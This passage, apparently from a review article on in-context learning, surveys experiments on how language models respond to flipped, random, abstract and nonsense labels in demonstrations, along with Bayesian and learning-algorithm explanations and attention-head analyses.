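Models of similar size also differed widely. With eight flipped demonstrations, Gemma-3-4B still classified 81.6% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 55.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was less affected by changed labels than its base version on six of the eight tasks, in line with the earlier comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

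*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) measures the two influences separately, using three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and twelve demonstrations per prompt. For a task such as telling animals from foods, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the demonstrated label to the other one, first with ordinary labels and then with the two labels swapped. Half the sum of these margins is the part due to the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part due to what the words mean.

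The two parts were nearly equal, at 2.7 to 2.9 natural-log units for the demonstrations and 2.2 to 2.7 for word meaning. With ordinary labels, they add up to a strong preference for the right answer. With flipped labels, they almost cancel out, and the model is nearly undecided. A model can therefore score near 50% even when it responds strongly to the labels in its prompt.

Adding demonstrations can make up for inverted or meaningless labels, but not always. In one setting of *Seeing the Unseen* (March 2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, both kinds of labels did poorly with few demonstrations but eventually caught up with the original labels as more were added. In another setting, with labels such as "porn" and "gambling", meaningless labels did worse than the originals regardless of the number of demonstrations.

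The tests from 2025 and 2026 cover models with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The evidence on flipped labels in larger models still comes from the 2023 experiments on long-outdated models such as PaLM-540B. None of these studies tested the strongest current models.

### Demonstrations that resemble the test input

Tests like these usually use randomly chosen demonstrations, but many practical systems pick the labeled examples closest to each new input, which makes correct labels more important. Hajishirzi and three of her coauthors on the random-label paper were among the first to report this, in *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022). The study tested GPT-J with channel scoring on three sets of customer reviews. Gold and random labels gave similar accuracy when the demonstrations were chosen at random, as before, but random labels did significantly worse when the demonstrations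 were the reviews most similar to the input.

They attribute this to what they call the copying effect, in which a model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the test input. For example, if a review saying that a music player isn't worth its price is labeled "great", the model is likely to label a similar complaint "great" too.

In an extreme version of the test, they put the test input itself among the demonstrations. GPT-J repeated the attached label 90.8% of the time when that label was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. With ordinary demonstrations and correct labels, GPT-J misclassified only about 16% of the reviews in that dataset. The larger GPT-NeoX copied the label more often, 94.2% of the time when it was correct and 81.7% when it was wrong.

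The effect matters when random labels are used because no labeled data exist. Z-ICL is a method that does this without even a set of typical inputs. It searches a large body of text for sentences similar to the test input, but uses the sentence next to each match, which is likely to be on the same subject without being too close in wording. It then labels these sentences at random with synonyms of the candidate answers, such as "good" in place of "great", so that the model cannot copy an answer directly.

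On six datasets from domains that the text collection covered, GPT-J with channel scoring averaged 65.8% with Z-ICL and 61.0% with no demonstrations. Z-ICL without its two precautions against copying averaged 58.5%. With real demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 67.9% when the labels were gold and 67.4% when they were random. Lyu and colleagues describe Z-ICL as "on par" with labeled demonstrations, which is roughly true on these six datasets, but Z-ICL trailed labeled demonstrations by about five points on three datasets from other domains.

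In *Learn to Select* (November 2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of retrieving demonstrations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and concluded that correct labels can matter substantially. Reversing the labels did more harm when the model judged sentiment than when it told subjective sentences from objective ones. They suggest this is because swapping "positive" and "negative" contradicts the text more directly.

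*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026) tests what happens when retrieved examples conflict with written instructions. Social scientists often give a model a codebook that defines each category, along with similar examples that people have already labeled. The researchers kept the retrieved texts and the correct definitions but reassigned the examples' labels.

For Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the weighted F1 score on reports of political violence in Pakistan from .806 to .430. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories according to how common they are. Removing the codebook as well lowered the score only to .402, so the correct definitions did little to counter the misleading examples.

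The model could follow the new mapping when the prompt was consistent. With definitions changed to match the reassigned labels, Llama-3.3-70B scored .793 against the new mapping. With the changed definitions but the original labels on the examples, it scored .392.

Much of the benefit of retrieval may come from the labels of similar texts. On the same dataset, taking the most common label among the 20 retrieved examples, without using a language model, gave about 90% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from having the examples in its prompt. On average, 76% of the retrieved examples shared one label, so consistently changing the labels could make most of these examples support a wrong answer.

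With the codebook in the prompt, reassigned labels lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score more on news reports of protests (from .639 to .566) than on sentences from party manifestos (from .570 to .543). The reassignment was systematic, so these results don't show how much harm a few scattered labeling mistakes would do.

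## Recognising a task or learning it

Most of these tests came after Min and colleagues had published their own interpretation. Min and colleagues argued that whether a language model learns at test time depends on how learning is defined. If learning a task strictly means capturing the input-label mapping in the demonstrations, their results suggest that the models did not learn new tasks. The models did learn under a broader definition, which includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format of the demonstrations and thereby making better predictions.

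The argument for the strict verdict has four steps:

1. Random labels destroy the mapping in the demonstrations, yet accuracy barely falls.
2. The models' accuracy therefore doesn't depend on that mapping.
3. The models still match inputs to labels better than chance, so they must have the mapping from somewhere else, and pretraining is the only other source. A model that has seen many reviews already connects praise with the word "positive".
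4. Demonstrations therefore help a model find a mapping it already has, and don't teach it a new one.

Stable accuracy with random labels doesn't show that a model can't learn from the pairing of inputs and labels. In these benchmark tasks, the gold labels agree with what a model knows from pretraining, so a model that could learn from the pairing would gain little from it. Random labels contain no consistent rule, so the model would fall back on its prior knowledge and its accuracy would barely change. To distinguish it from a model that can't use the pairing, researchers need labels that consistently contradict the model's prior knowledge or have no connection to it. Later flipped-label experiments show that many models do respond to the pairing.

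Min and colleagues suspected that written instructions, like demonstrations, prompt a model to recover an ability it already has rather than teach it a new task. They didn't test this, but cited Webson and Pavlick's (2022) finding that irrelevant or misleading instructions did little harm. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had also described demonstrations as a way of locating a known task, but concluded that demonstrations were unnecessary. Min and colleagues disagreed because they considered demonstrations the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt a model.

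### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a theory of how a model might locate a known task, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that shapes its content and structure. Biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, a nationality and an occupation, in that order. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" is unlike an ordinary document, but a model that infers the shared concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

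For a finite set of concepts, the prediction is a weighted average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). Xie and colleagues proved that the weight on the right concept approaches 1 as the number of demonstrations grows, if each demonstration provides enough evidence to outweigh the noise from unnatural jumps between examples. The proof assumes that the concept was among those in the pretraining data. In experiments with an artificial language built from five concepts, small models became more accurate with more and longer demonstrations, but they failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

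The results with random labels seemed to fit this theory well. In the Stanford AI Lab post, Xie and Min explain that the inputs, the label space, the format and the mapping all provide evidence about the concept. Random labels remove only the mapping and add some noise, so the other three may still be enough to identify the task.

But the fit is weak support for the claim that models don't learn mappings. The proof covers only demonstrations that follow the true concept, so it doesn't apply directly to random labels. A Bayesian learner can also make full use of how inputs are paired with labels and still pass the random-label test. Suppose a model considers two rules, the ordinary one and its reverse, and starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary one. Each correctly labelled demonstration doubles those odds and each wrongly labelled one halves them. With 8 correct and 8 wrong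 labels, the odds are still 99 to 1. The reverse rule becomes the more likely one only if at least 12 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens in about 4% of prompts with random labels. If all 16 labels are flipped, the odds are about 660 to 1 in favour of the reverse rule.

Tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining are harder to explain. Xie and Min discuss an experiment by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned an artificial task from demonstrations that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and performed it almost perfectly. They suggest that a model could build such a task from familiar pieces, for example by classifying the input as usual and then swapping the label names. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) develops a similar idea, that although Bayesian inference can't directly select a task with zero probability in pretraining, a model may be able to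 carry it out as a series of subtasks it knows. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because if a model can combine known pieces freely, there may be little difference between recognising a task and learning one.

### Learning algorithms in the prompt

Other researchers have asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can run a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression problems. Each prompt used a new random w and contained pairs of inputs x and outputs y = w·x, so the model had to work out w from the pairs and couldn't memorize it.

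With no noise in the data, the predictions of a 16-layer model closely matched those of ordinary least squares, the textbook method that minimizes squared error. With noise, they matched ridge regression, which estimates w as

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The noise has variance σ², and τ² is the variance of w across the training problems. With one-dimensional inputs this becomes ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²). For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with σ² = τ², the estimate is 10/6 ≈ 1.67, compared with 2 for least squares. Swapping the two outputs lowers it to 1.33, so this kind of learner's estimate depends on which output is paired with which input.

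Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer can compute a step of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, within a fixed number of layers. In practice, the algorithm that best described a model's predictions depended on the number of layers in the model. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

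These results are consistent with the Bayesian account. When w and the noise both follow normal distributions, ridge regression gives the average value of w that a Bayesian would infer from the examples, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. The training problems supply the prior. A model that is running a learning algorithm can therefore also be inferring which of the possible tasks it faces.

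The experiments show what a transformer can do when trained specifically to learn in context, as MetaICL was. Language models pretrained on ordinary text may work differently. According to *From Words to Numbers* (2024), researchers still disagreed about how far such models carry out gradient descent on their demonstrations.

### Random, abstract and gold labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure the two abilities separately in pretrained language models. In pure task recognition, a model would make the same prediction if it saw the inputs and labels as two separate lists, without knowing which belonged together. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs. They compared three settings:

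| Setting | Labels | Prompt wording | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Natural | Both |
| Random | Drawn by chance from the label space | Natural | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently | No hint of the task | Task learning |

They assigned the abstract labels afresh for every prompt, because even digits carry associations. The models leaned towards reading "0" as negative, for example.

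The team tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, but large ones gained a lot. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but stayed below its gold-label score. Abstract labels worked better for sentiment tasks than for inference tasks, which are harder.

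This accounts for part of the disagreement over random labels. Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between gold and random labels widens with larger models and more demonstrations than Min and colleagues mostly used. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Yoo and colleagues measured a large drop in GPT-J, which has only 6 billion parameters.

The three settings don't separate the abilities as neatly as the table suggests. A model that is good at using the pairing may also be more easily misled by random labels, so its score with random labels could stay flat even if its recognition improved. The abstract setting doesn't require the model to learn a new distinction, because the model can recognise that film reviews are either good or bad and use the demonstrations only to find out which digit stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that matching demonstrations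 to concepts from pretraining could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Kossen and colleagues' private-message task is a stricter test of learning, because the mapping itself was new. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) breaks the question down further by examining which components of a task's definition a model recovers from its demonstrations.

### Recognition and learning inside the network

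Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, watched similar abilities develop in a two-layer transformer. They gave it an artificial problem in which an item's label depends on the task, so the model had to infer the task from four labelled examples. With three possible tasks, the model first ignored the examples and reached 30% to 40% accuracy. It then used the labels without connecting them to their inputs, and reached about 75%. Finally, it combined each input with its label and reached 100%. Accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose during the second phase.

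Labels alone can help a model by letting it rule out a wrong answer. Suppose there are two tasks, each giving K items K different labels, and no item has the same label in both. A test item has two candidate labels, one per task. If one of them belongs to another item in the prompt, the other must be correct. With four examples this happens with probability 4/(K−1), and otherwise the model has to guess. For K = 8, the expected accuracy is 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 79%. When the team restricted models to this mechanism, their accuracy matched the prediction almost exactly.

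Minegishi and colleagues propose that similar mechanisms explain why language models tolerate random labels. They found a comparable split in function between the early and late layers of GPT2-XL, but didn't test whether it causes the tolerance.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (September 2025) looked for the two abilities in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They classed a head as a recognition head if it pushed the model towards the label words as a group, and as a learning head if it favoured the correct label over the others. Then they removed the top 3% of each kind and measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels, whether right or wrong.

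In Llama-3-8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of valid answers from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%. The model still usually answered with one of the valid options but chose the correct one less often.

Two further tests support the separation. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving no meaningful mapping to learn, removing the learning heads hardly mattered, while removing the recognition heads greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", the pattern reversed. This also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular label words and don't pick out whatever labels a prompt uses.

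The terms "recognition head" and "learning head" are somewhat stronger than the measurements support. A head counts as a learning head if it favours the right answer, whether the mapping came from the prompt or from pretraining, and these heads attended mostly to the test input. The arbitrary-label test is better evidence of learning, because a model can't know in advance that "1" means positive. Recognition covers only the set of possible answers. When Yang and colleagues added the output of the recognition heads to zero-shot prompts, accuracy rose to about the level reached with demonstrations. But their models could answer with any word, whereas Min and colleagues compared only the valid labels, so some of this benefit could not have arisen in the 2022 experiments.

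### Identical labels and nonsense labels

Liu (May 2026) argues that neither recognition nor Bayesian inference explains the effect of unusual labels in the demonstrations. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy collapsed, sometimes abruptly. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels. Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). In four models, these words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. The tasks were very simple, some with only 10 test items per label, and the models were small.

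In Liu's view, varied nonsense labels match no coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and return to sensible answers such as "dog". But such a learner could also infer that the answers in this prompt are arbitrary words. Suppose it initially considers animal names a million times more likely than arbitrary words. If each nonsense label is 100 times more likely under the arbitrary-word hypothesis, eight of them shift the odds by a factor of 10¹⁶, to ten billion to one in favour of that hypothesis. The concept is a plausible one for a language model, since programmers routinely use "foo" and "bar" as placeholders. Liu accepts similar reasoning for identical labels, which are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

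The low probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the nonsense labels suppressed it. In Liu's four-way version of the task, the correct word had a probability of 0.2% or less even with no demonstrations, yet the models ranked it above the other three labels 80% to 95% of the time. The nonsense labels may therefore only have failed to raise the probability of "dog". A better test would be whether the model still gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

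Liu's other argument is based on the model's internal layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when all the demonstrations were mislabelled, but later layers overrode it. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would produce the right answer and then discard it. But the theory of Xie and colleagues concerns the model's final probabilities, not the order in which layers compute them. A model could identify the animal first and then determine what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

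The effect of order is harder to reconcile with the theory. One correctly labelled "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, but made no difference when placed first. If demonstrations are independent examples of a single task, their order should carry almost no information about the task. Xie and colleagues had already seen accuracy vary by 10% to 40% with the order of examples in their artificial language, where the pretraining data met the theory's assumptions by design. Even there, the trained networks only approximated the ideal Bayesian learner.
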